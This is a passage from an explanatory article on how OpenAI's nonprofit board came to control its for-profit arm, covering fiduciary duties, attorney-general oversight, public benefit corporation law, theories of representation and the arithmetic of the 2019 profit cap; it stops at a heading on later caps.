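# Could OpenAI's nonprofit board act for all of humanity while investors held stakes in the company?

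## The charity, the company and the investors

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence developer best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, has a charity at the top of its corporate structure. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its legal purpose (the mission) is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Since 2019, a separate business under the nonprofit, in which outside investors and employees have held stakes, has built and sold the AI.

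The nonprofit was OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025, when it became the OpenAI Foundation. The operating company below it began as OpenAI LP, became OpenAI Global, LLC, and is now OpenAI Group PBC. Under all these names, the nonprofit's directors have had final authority over the operating company, at least on paper.

### Profits and votes

Charities in the United States may set up for-profit subsidiaries and bring investors' money into them, as Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. It is less obvious how a charity stays in charge once outsiders have invested billions. A share in a company normally carries both a claim on the profits and a vote in choosing the directors, who run the business, but founders can separate these two rights.

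Many technology companies do this to some degree. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has one class of stock with one vote per share and another, for insiders only, with ten. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity and a firm majority of its votes, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes.

OpenAI's 2019 arrangement used a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business, and limited partners contribute money and share in the profits. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company owned by the nonprofit. It also managed a subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, so the nonprofit's board directed both businesses. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter,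 2026). That stake gave Microsoft no power to replace the people in charge.

Aprill and colleagues could not find the exact share of the subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, that the nonprofit owned, but they concluded that it must have been 50% or less. The nonprofit had reported on its tax return that the subsidiary was not a "controlled entity" under a rule that defines control as owning more than half. The nonprofit's control came from the roles of general partner and manager, and would have been the same with a much smaller financial interest.

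*Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the company's operating agreement, under which its duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Investors also accepted a cap on the profit they could receive, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring plans, argued that the pre-2025 arrangement depended on both the operating company's contractual duty to put the mission first and the nonprofit's full power of management. That seems right. If the nonprofit had lacked that power, someone else would have chosen the managers, and the duty would have depended on their goodwill. The duty was needed too, because investors could otherwise have complained each time the board gave up profit for the mission.

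Since October 2025 the operating company has been a corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors because it holds special shares called Class N stock.

Other well-known businesses have a charity or foundation above them, but few closely resemble OpenAI. Fried and Reiter point out that Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do, but the bodies that control them have missions that fit well with making money. OpenAI has both outside investors and a mission that might one day require large losses. Fried and Reiter know of only two other companies with such a sharp conflict built in from the start, the AI developer Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

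### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organisation or purpose they serve, not for personal gain. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. They must maximise the company's long-term value for the stockholders, and may look after employees, customers or the public only as far as this helps to do so.

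*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* shows how narrow directors' duties to stockholders are. The plaintiff, James McRitchie, argued that most of Meta's investors also hold stakes across the whole economy, so directors who damage society to raise Meta's profits hurt their own stockholders. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. He acknowledged the consequence with the example of a factory that can choose between a clean process and a cheaper, dirtier one. The owners keep all the extra profit from the dirty process, while most of the harm falls on the neighbours. Directors of an AI company under the ordinary rule would likewise have reason to weigh harm to outsiders only where it also hurt the stockholders' investment in the company.

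Laster added that founders can write different duties into a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Lawyers still argue over how far that freedom goes. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024), some commentators treat the pursuit of stockholder wealth as a default that the parties may change, while others treat it as mandatory.

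A charity has no stockholders. Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofit corporations and forms them under its general business law, but according to Aprill and colleagues, their directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. The leading example is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case that arose from a family quarrel. Fred Kirby was president of his family's charitable foundation and chairman of Alleghany, whose stock made up 80% of the foundation's assets. In 1985 the foundation swapped that stock for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The state's attorney general challenged the swap, but the court let it stand because the terms were fair and the foundation's charitable work had not suffered. The court saw the underlying question as whether the directors had acted consistently with the foundation's purposes. A director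 who holds office in both the charity and the company is therefore not automatically in breach of duty.

The same case shows how a charity's board can come to choose itself. In a corporation without stock, "members" elect the directors, and in the Kirby foundation the members also elected new members. By 1984 Fred Kirby was the only member left. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and two years later the six of them voted his three siblings off the board and took their places, which the court also upheld.

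OpenAI's arrangement is simpler. Fried and Reiter report that its certificate makes the directors themselves the members, so only sitting directors can elect or remove directors. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals", meaning that they act on behalf of others who cannot dismiss them. Neither investors nor the public can vote out the board, even if it pursues the mission further than investors would like or stops taking it seriously.

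### Who can sue for humanity

Stockholders who think that directors have failed them can vote, put forward proposals and sue, as Morrison (2015) notes in *Enforcing the Duties of Nonprofit Fiduciaries*. A charity's beneficiaries generally cannot do any of these things. Brody, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, describes them as an "indefinite class". This class is usually much smaller than the general public, such as the patients of a hospital or the students of a school. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity, but a person who believes that its board has betrayed humanity normally still cannot take it to court.

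The state attorney general acts on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. Every state gives its attorney general this role, which American law inherited from the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Attorney General Kathy Jennings as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity'". California's attorney general may also protect charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI does much of its business, but Aprill and colleagues add that only Delaware can decide questions about who sits on the nonprofit board. The federal tax authority does little to hold a charity to its original purpose. It mainly checks that the charity pursues some valid charitable purpose.

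Aprill and colleagues found few others who might sue. Delaware allows a charity's members to sue on its behalf, but at OpenAI the members are the directors, who would have to sue one another. Directors who have lost their seats might be able to sue. A court or the attorney general could also authorise a private person to sue, but this would be rare.

Nearly everything therefore depends on whether a public official decides to act. In April 2025 California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying Musk had not shown how it would benefit the public, according to Tong's Reuters report, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Aprill and colleagues expected little from the states, calling Delaware "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and pointing to regulators' depleted budgets. They were too pessimistic about oversight of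 OpenAI's restructuring. Jennings's office spent more than a year reviewing it, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and obtained a list of binding conditions. But a restructuring is a single public event with documents to approve or refuse, and it is harder for a state office to follow the board's ordinary decisions about safety and money month after month.

### The public benefit corporation

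The operating company's present form, the public benefit corporation or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors have more than profit to think about. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC's managers to balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
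- the public benefit, or benefits, named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The statute sets no weights or order of priority for the interests directors must balance. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve it, which is an easy standard to meet. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the affected people. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold between them at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $80 billion to $90 billion that Aprill and colleagues gave as OpenAI's reported value, 2% would have cost at least $1.6 billion.

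Until the summer of 2026, there was almost no case law on what PBC directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). The Court of Chancery then decided *Drakes Landing* on 29 July. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two of its lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public's. The stockholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested and had never challenged how they weighed the public's interests, and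 the court dismissed the case. Greco and Guarnera, in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), stress how much protection the ruling gives to directors who inform themselves and have no personal stake in the outcome.

That protection lets PBC directors give up profit for the public's sake, or favour profit instead, with little fear of a lawsuit. Critics objected to OpenAI's plan in May 2025 for this reason. Page Hedley, a former employee, told Frazier that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, and that the PBC form would not preserve that obligation by default. The attorneys general later partly addressed the objection by securing a clause that makes the mission the only consideration on safety and security issues.

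### Main steps, 2015 to 2026

Fried and Reiter trace most of this sequence; the dates of Delaware's review come from the Delaware Department of Justice.

- **2015:** Altman, Musk, Brockman and others found OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit.
- **2018:** Musk leaves the nonprofit board.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **17 November 2023:** The nonprofit board dismisses Altman as chief executive.
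- **22 November 2023:** The board agrees to take Altman back, and most of its members give up their seats.
- **9 October 2024:** Jennings opens her review of OpenAI's restructuring.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces a plan that would end the nonprofit's control.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI abandons that part of the plan.
- **28 October 2025:** The recapitalization turns the operating company into a PBC without a profit cap, and the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint its directors.
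- **29 July 2026:** The Court of Chancery decides *Drakes Landing*.
- **28 October 2026:** Deadline for the nonprofit to have at least two directors who do not sit on the operating company's board.

The nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission and legal control of the business that is supposed to carry it out. Investors have had no votes to stop them, but they can refuse to provide more money, which the company will need. Employees with a stake in the company's value can also leave.

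## 2015 to 2018: the promise to act for humanity

OpenAI's founders registered the nonprofit in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in whatever way would probably do the most good for everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders meant to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

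They also hoped that AI would reach people widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced their statement that day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

### The purpose in the certificate

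A charity's certificate of incorporation restricts what it may do later more than an announcement does, because the certificate states the purpose that the directors' duties serve. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's attorney general, includes a copy of its 2015 certificate. The nonprofit's stated purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would "benefit the public", and OpenAI would seek to make it open source, free for others to use and change, "when applicable". The certificate does not mention humanity, AGI or safety. It barred the nonprofit from existing for anyone's private gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes.

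The familiar wording of the nonprofit's purpose came later, and Not For Private Gain quotes it from an amended certificate that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020, after the first investors had joined. The bylaws gave the directors, as the nonprofit's only members, a vote on such changes. In August 2017 OpenAI listed Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark as its three directors. The directors therefore have a duty to the purpose and also a say in what it is. Their freedom to change it is limited, because an attorney general can make a charity use donations for the purposes for which it received them.

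OpenAI repeated the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the 2017 form, which an officer signed under penalty of perjury. But OpenAI wrote them in a box for describing the charity's main activity, so they are better evidence of what it was doing in 2017 than of a promise never to seek profits.

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that its founding promises were binding. He said that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a specific purpose and had to honour it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported his claim that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers said that whether such a trust existed was still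 being litigated. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had called the question "a toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring in 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors who reached that answer had to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken a trust, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. So no court in the case has decided whether the founders' promises to donors bind OpenAI.

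OpenAI also describes its mission on its tax returns. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI cut the statement in its 2024 return from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and dropped any mention of safety. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, considers the loss of "safely" a significant shift. The new wording may well show a change of emphasis, but it did not change the directors' legal duty, which comes from the certificate. A tax return only describes a charity's purpose.

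### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of the principles it would use to carry out its mission. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI wrote. Fiduciary duty is a legal term, but publishing the Charter did not create a legal duty to humanity or change the directors' existing duty to the nonprofit and its purpose.

OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that might get in the way of broad benefit. It also promised to avoid helping anyone use AI in ways that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It had become more cautious about openness than in 2015. It still published most of its research but expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

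OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

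A company that kept this promise would give up the race just when winning was worth most. The promise is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to AGI. And the clause applies only when a rival is ahead, so it would not require OpenAI to slow down if OpenAI were in the lead, however dangerous the race had become.

Not For Private Gain took the idea further in its letter of April 2025. OpenAI had told the American government that the country needed to stay ahead of China. The campaigners replied that, if that was true, the nonprofit could offer its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. The mission doesn't require OpenAI itself to build artificial general intelligence, and under the Charter OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others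 achieve it.

The Charter gained some legal weight in 2019, when investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI LP's obligation to it came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Those agreements gave outsiders no way to complain if OpenAI broke its promises. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the operating company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". An attorney general could argue that this requires OpenAI to follow the principles, but on a plain reading OpenAI has only promised to publish them.

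In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning a fiduciary duty to humanity or a promise to assist a rival. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is vaguer than the Charter, though it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) noted that AGI had become less central than in 2018. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

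### Serving a purpose and representing people

Not For Private Gain quotes a 2017 interview in which Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." In 2018, he said OpenAI had published its Charter so that the public would hold it to account.

Accountability to people requires more than loyalty to a purpose. The trustees of a cancer research fund may serve its purpose well without speaking for cancer patients. A patient who dislikes their grants can accuse them of spending badly, but hardly of misrepresenting anyone. OpenAI's directors are in much the same legal position. The 2025 memorandum lists the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries" among those to whom the directors owe duties, but under the same clause they fulfil those duties by furthering the mission with loyalty and care.

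The comparison with cancer research is limited, because nearly everyone agrees that less cancer would be a success, but people disagree about what would benefit humanity. OpenAI's directors have to decide whose idea of benefit to follow before they can serve the purpose, so it matters whether they represent anyone.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin set out the best-known tests of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). One is authorisation, meaning that other people have given the representative the right to act for them. OpenAI's board fails this test. Under the bylaws, the lawyer who signed the incorporation papers appointed the first directors, and the board has elected its own members since. Delaware allowed the nonprofit to exist, but nobody asked the beneficiaries whether these directors should act for them.

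Under Pitkin's test of accountability, representatives must answer for what they have done to the people they represent, who can punish or remove a bad one. Only fellow directors can vote out an OpenAI director. The nearest thing to outside accountability comes from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected by the voters of those states, where about half of one percent of the world's people live. Publishing the Charter helps critics show that OpenAI has broken a promise, but gives them no way to enforce it.

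Pitkin thought both tests were incomplete because they cover how representation begins and ends but not what the representative does in between. She held that representing people means acting in their interests while staying responsive to them. A representative may use independent judgment and sometimes go against people's wishes, but owes them a good reason for doing so. The people must also be able to judge and act for themselves, or the relationship is closer to looking after a small child.

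A board that refused a profitable but dangerous release might serve people's interests very well, so OpenAI's directors could meet the first half of this test. Responsiveness is harder to meet because the bylaws give the directors no regular way to learn what people outside want. The operating company must now publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. This helps, but the company can report progress without answering anyone's objections.

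Later theorists have been more accepting of representatives whom nobody elected. The singer Bono once said that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they had never asked him to. Laura Montanaro, in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), argued that self-appointed representatives can have democratic legitimacy, but only if they speak for people who are affected by a decision and have no vote on it, and if those people have some way to authorise them and hold them to account.

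Montanaro's argument partly supports OpenAI, because what a company in California decides to release affects people in Lagos and Jakarta, who have no vote in the United States. But those people have little means of authorising OpenAI's board or holding it to account. OpenAI's users, of whom it claimed more than 500 million in May 2025, can leave. But cancelling a subscription is mostly a judgment on the product, and people who have never used ChatGPT don't have that option. OpenAI's directors also legally control a company that builds the technology, whereas Bono could only speak, and others could ignore him.

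### Conflicting interests and people not yet born

OpenAI's early documents lean towards sharing AI's benefits widely. In the 2017 registration, OpenAI wanted them "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and the first heading in the Charter is "broadly distributed benefits". Neither document contains a rule for deciding who should lose when someone must. Suppose that a new model would make medicine cheaper for billions of people but put ten million out of work. If the mission requires every person to gain, OpenAI should not release the model until someone has found a way to compensate those workers, but if only the total benefit matters, it may release the model at once.

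Altman acknowledged a conflict of this kind in 2026. He said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some "empowerment" (people's freedom to use AI for their own ends) for more "resilience" against AI's dangers. He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed.

Such conflicts are sharper between people alive now and people born later. A seventy-year-old with a fatal illness may want powerful AI as soon as possible, in case it brings a cure. People born in the next century would lose little if AGI came ten years later, but they could lose everything if careless development ruined the world they would live in. What the board ought to do could therefore depend on whether "all of humanity" includes people not yet born.

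Neither the Charter nor the 2025 memorandum mentions future generations, but charities often serve future people. A conservation trust protects a forest for later visitors, and a university invests its endowment partly for students not yet born. It would be odd to read OpenAI's mission as covering only people alive when AGI is built. Future people can therefore be beneficiaries, but no one can represent them in Pitkin's full sense because they cannot authorise, complain or reply.

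The philosopher Derek Parfit described a further difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions change who meets whom, and so which children are born. Someone born after a reckless decision about AI might never have existed without it, so they cannot easily say that it left them worse off. A board can avoid this problem by asking what life will be like for whoever is alive later.

The board must still decide how much weight to give future people. There may be so many of them that a small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any benefit today. The directors could also use this reasoning to justify almost any harm today if they believed it would help the future enough, and nobody from the future could tell them they were wrong.

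### For and against a board that chooses itself

The best argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that no one else could speak for all of humanity. No election includes everyone, governments answer to their own citizens, and the unborn cannot vote. Someone will make the decisions about AI anyway. In an email of May 2015, Altman wrote that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A board that must serve everyone seems better than one that must serve Google's shareholders. If investors or a government could replace the directors, they would probably choose people who would serve them rather than humanity.

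The case against the board's claim to act for humanity is that the directors decide what humanity's interest is, judge whether they have served it, and choose their successors. A child's guardian also acts without the child's consent, but a court can remove the guardian, and the child can object once grown. Michael Saward argued in *The Representative Claim* (2006) that people who claim to represent a group also offer a picture of that group and its interests. OpenAI's account of what humanity needs has changed. In 2015 it was open research, and in 2018 it was more caution about publishing. By 2026 Altman wanted as many people as possible to have AI, and "huge amounts of AI infrastructure". Each version may have been right, but each also suited OpenAI's plans at the time.

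Humanity cannot elect directors, but that does not mean the directors must choose all their own successors. Universities, courts or other charities could appoint some of them. These outsiders would not represent humanity either, but their appointees would not owe their seats to existing directors. The founders' bylaws gave no outsider the right to appoint directors.

### Asking the public

OpenAI has made some attempts to find out what people want. In May 2023 the nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It told applicants that the results would not bind its decisions for the time being. The grants also gave the public no say over who should sit on the board.

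In April 2025, while the attorneys general were already reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise the nonprofit. Its members were Dolores Huerta, a labour leader; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher; Robert Ross, the former head of a large Californian health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of Bono's ONE Campaign. Daniel Zingale, a former Californian health official, convened it. The commission asked a wide range of community organisations for ideas and contacted every group that had just petitioned California's attorney general to act against OpenAI.

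The commission dealt with the nonprofit's charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI's lawyers described its role as advisory and said it was meant to help AI benefit "the citizens of California and beyond". In July, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety and accountability. The board had already decided in May, after consulting civic leaders and the two attorneys general, that the nonprofit would keep control of the operating company. Unlike the commission, the attorneys general could have gone to court over that decision.

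Altman's 2026 principles are more ambitious than either exercise. He wrote that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", not only by AI labs. He did not name a process or any decision that OpenAI would hand over to one.

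## 2019 to 2023: investors join under a profit cap

By early 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the research they wanted. Donors had pledged $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI raised only $130.5 million as a nonprofit, according to Not for Private Gain. According to Fortune (2026), Musk balked at paying what he had pledged and insisted on control. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough" to raise the money as a charity.

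OpenAI wanted much of the money for computing power. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most, and that it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit could borrow, but it had no shares to sell to investors or to offer employees, who could get shares at an ordinary startup. In his email of May 2015, Altman had already imagined a nonprofit holding the technology for the world while the people who built it earned "startup-like compensation".

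OpenAI needed investors because it had chosen to pursue its mission by building AGI, which would take billions of dollars. In the Charter, it argued that it had to be at the forefront of AI to have any influence, and that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. A charity that studied the risks and advised governments could have done a lot with $130.5 million.

### The companies under the nonprofit

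OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019 and called it a "capped-profit" company. By 2023 there were several companies under the nonprofit.

| Entity | Who had a stake | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | Nobody | The nonprofit, whose board had the final say |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit alone | Ran OpenAI LP as general partner and OpenAI Global, LLC as manager |
| OpenAI LP | Investors and employees, as limited partners | Employed most of the staff in 2019, about 100 people |
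| A holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | Held 51% of OpenAI Global, LLC |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The holding company and Microsoft | The operating company in which Microsoft had its 49% |

Accounts differ on the middle layers of OpenAI's corporate structure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the holding company, while Aprill and colleagues name OpenAI LP as the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC. Fried and Reiter date OpenAI Global, LLC to 2019, but OpenAI's announcement that March mentioned only OpenAI LP. The difference matters little for control, because OpenAI GP LLC ran both OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global, LLC and had no outside owners.

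The nonprofit also had a tax reason to stay in charge. In *St. David's Health Care System*, a charity had put its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company. A federal appeals court said it would presume that such a charity was still serving its charitable purpose if it kept control. Aprill and colleagues think OpenAI designed its structure with great care to protect its tax exemption. OpenAI Global, LLC chose to pay tax as a corporation, which kept its business income from counting as the nonprofit's own.

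The first investors included Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Khosla put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. He told Fortune that this was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. He admitted in a letter of apology to his own investors that the deal looked "foolhardy".

Microsoft followed in July 2019 with $1 billion and supplied cloud computing through its Azure service. Later commitments brought its total to $13 billion, a figure Microsoft first disclosed in a regulatory filing in autumn 2024, GeekWire reported. It had paid $11.6 billion of this by 30 September 2025, according to a later filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

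### Control and the warning to investors

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the company and that its principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. The other safeguards depended on this control. The company's operating agreement set out the nonprofit's powers in detail, but OpenAI had not published it when Not for Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general in May 2025. Outsiders knew only the passages OpenAI chose to quote.

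The second safeguard was the duty to put the mission above profit, which OpenAI stated in a large purple box at the start of the agreements that investors and employees signed. OpenAI told them that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner had no obligation to make one and could put all incoming cash back into research. So an investor whose contract allowed for a hundredfold return had no right to any payout.

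OpenAI similarly warned investors in OpenAI Global, LLC that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Investors might also go unpaid even if the technology worked, because OpenAI was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if this meant paying investors less or nothing.

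The warning made it hard for an investor to complain later, including in court, that the board had put the mission first. Fried and Reiter found no fiduciary duty in the 2019 structure that would have stopped the directors from harming investors. But the investors still hoped to profit. Khosla was investing other people's money, which he could hardly have donated, and he had bought the chance of a very large return.

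### Which directors could vote

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

In March 2019 the nonprofit board had eight members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other five were Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, so at most three members could have them and at least five would remain to vote on a conflict.

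How much this protected the mission depended on what the board treated as a conflict. OpenAI gave the example of payments to investors and employees, which is easy to recognise as a conflict. Decisions about when to launch a product are harder to classify. Delaying a launch for more safety testing costs the limited partners money, so directors with stakes should not vote on it if "conflict" is read broadly, but they could if it is read narrowly. The board itself would normally choose which reading to apply.

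The rule also covered only stakes in the partnership. Hoffman's foundation was an investor, but any return would go to the foundation, not him, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether he could vote on payouts. An employee without equity could still depend on the company's success for his salary and position. Even so, the rule was stricter than general charity law, which allows people with divided loyalties to serve and vote if the result is fair. At OpenAI, a director with a stake could not take part in the vote even if the decision was fair.

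### Keeping AGI out of the licences

Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, but only technology short of AGI. OpenAI's contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI. Altman told Congress that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

OpenAI also kept some freedom over whether to license its earlier technology. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission.

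The nonprofit board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic. This gave the directors a good deal of power over Microsoft, which had invested but had no vote. If they declared that a new system was AGI, Microsoft would have no claim to it, just when the technology had become most valuable.

The safeguard had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI defines AGI by how well a system does economically valuable work, so a system could be very dangerous, for instance if someone used it for a cyberattack, without meeting the definition. Microsoft could then have rights to that system under a licence. Second, declaring AGI would hurt Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, and the directors would have known this when they made the declaration.

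### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million.

If an investor puts in *I* under a cap of *m* times that amount, and the stake would earn *R* without a cap, the investor receives the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*. The nonprofit receives the rest.

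How the cap affects what an investor wants depends on whether they expect their returns to exceed it. Suppose the board holds back a model for further testing, and the delay lowers what the $10 million stake would earn by $200 million.

| Stake would earn, without the delay | With the delay | Investor loses | Nonprofit loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $600 million | $200 million | nothing |
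| $1.1 billion | $900 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion | nothing | $200 million |

Until an investor's returns reach the cap, a delay costs them as much as it would in an ordinary company. The cap removes only their interest in gains above it. Even an investor who is sure of reaching the cap would like to reach it soon, because OpenAI limited the total return and not the return per year. A hundredfold return works out to about 58% a year over ten years, but 26% a year over twenty.

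The cap could still make investors more careful in one situation. For example, the same $10 million stake might be certain to earn $1 billion if OpenAI acts cautiously, while a reckless plan offers an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is better for the investor because it is worth $1.5 billion on average. With the cap, the investor can receive at most $1 billion, so the reckless plan is worth only $500 million on average and the cautious one is better. But this works only for investors who are already close to the cap.

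Khosla had probably not reached his profit cap by 2023. He paid $50 million for about 5% of a company worth $1 billion, and his cap was 100 times his investment, or $5 billion. His stake would be worth that much once the company was worth $100 billion, or more than $100 billion if later investors had reduced his percentage. OpenAI's reported value in late 2023 was $80 billion to $90 billion. So even one of the earliest investors, who had bought in at a very low price, still stood to gain on paper from every further rise in the company's value.

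TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people worried the structure was "limited" in name only. They were right about the years that followed, when the cap did little to restrain investors, but OpenAI had designed it for a much larger success. OpenAI expected AGI to create value "orders of magnitude" greater than what it would owe to investors and employees. Altman once said that a company with AGI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that no one group of investors should have that. If OpenAI had become that valuable, even a cap of 100 times the original investment would have left most of the wealth to the nonprofit.

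The profit cap also gave the nonprofit a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain, citing reports from 2023, put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, in addition to its right to all profits above the caps. Most of the money it could hope for would therefore come only if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale. The directors could not keep this money, and their duty was to the mission, but a board with plans for the money might also find delay expensive.

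### Later caps

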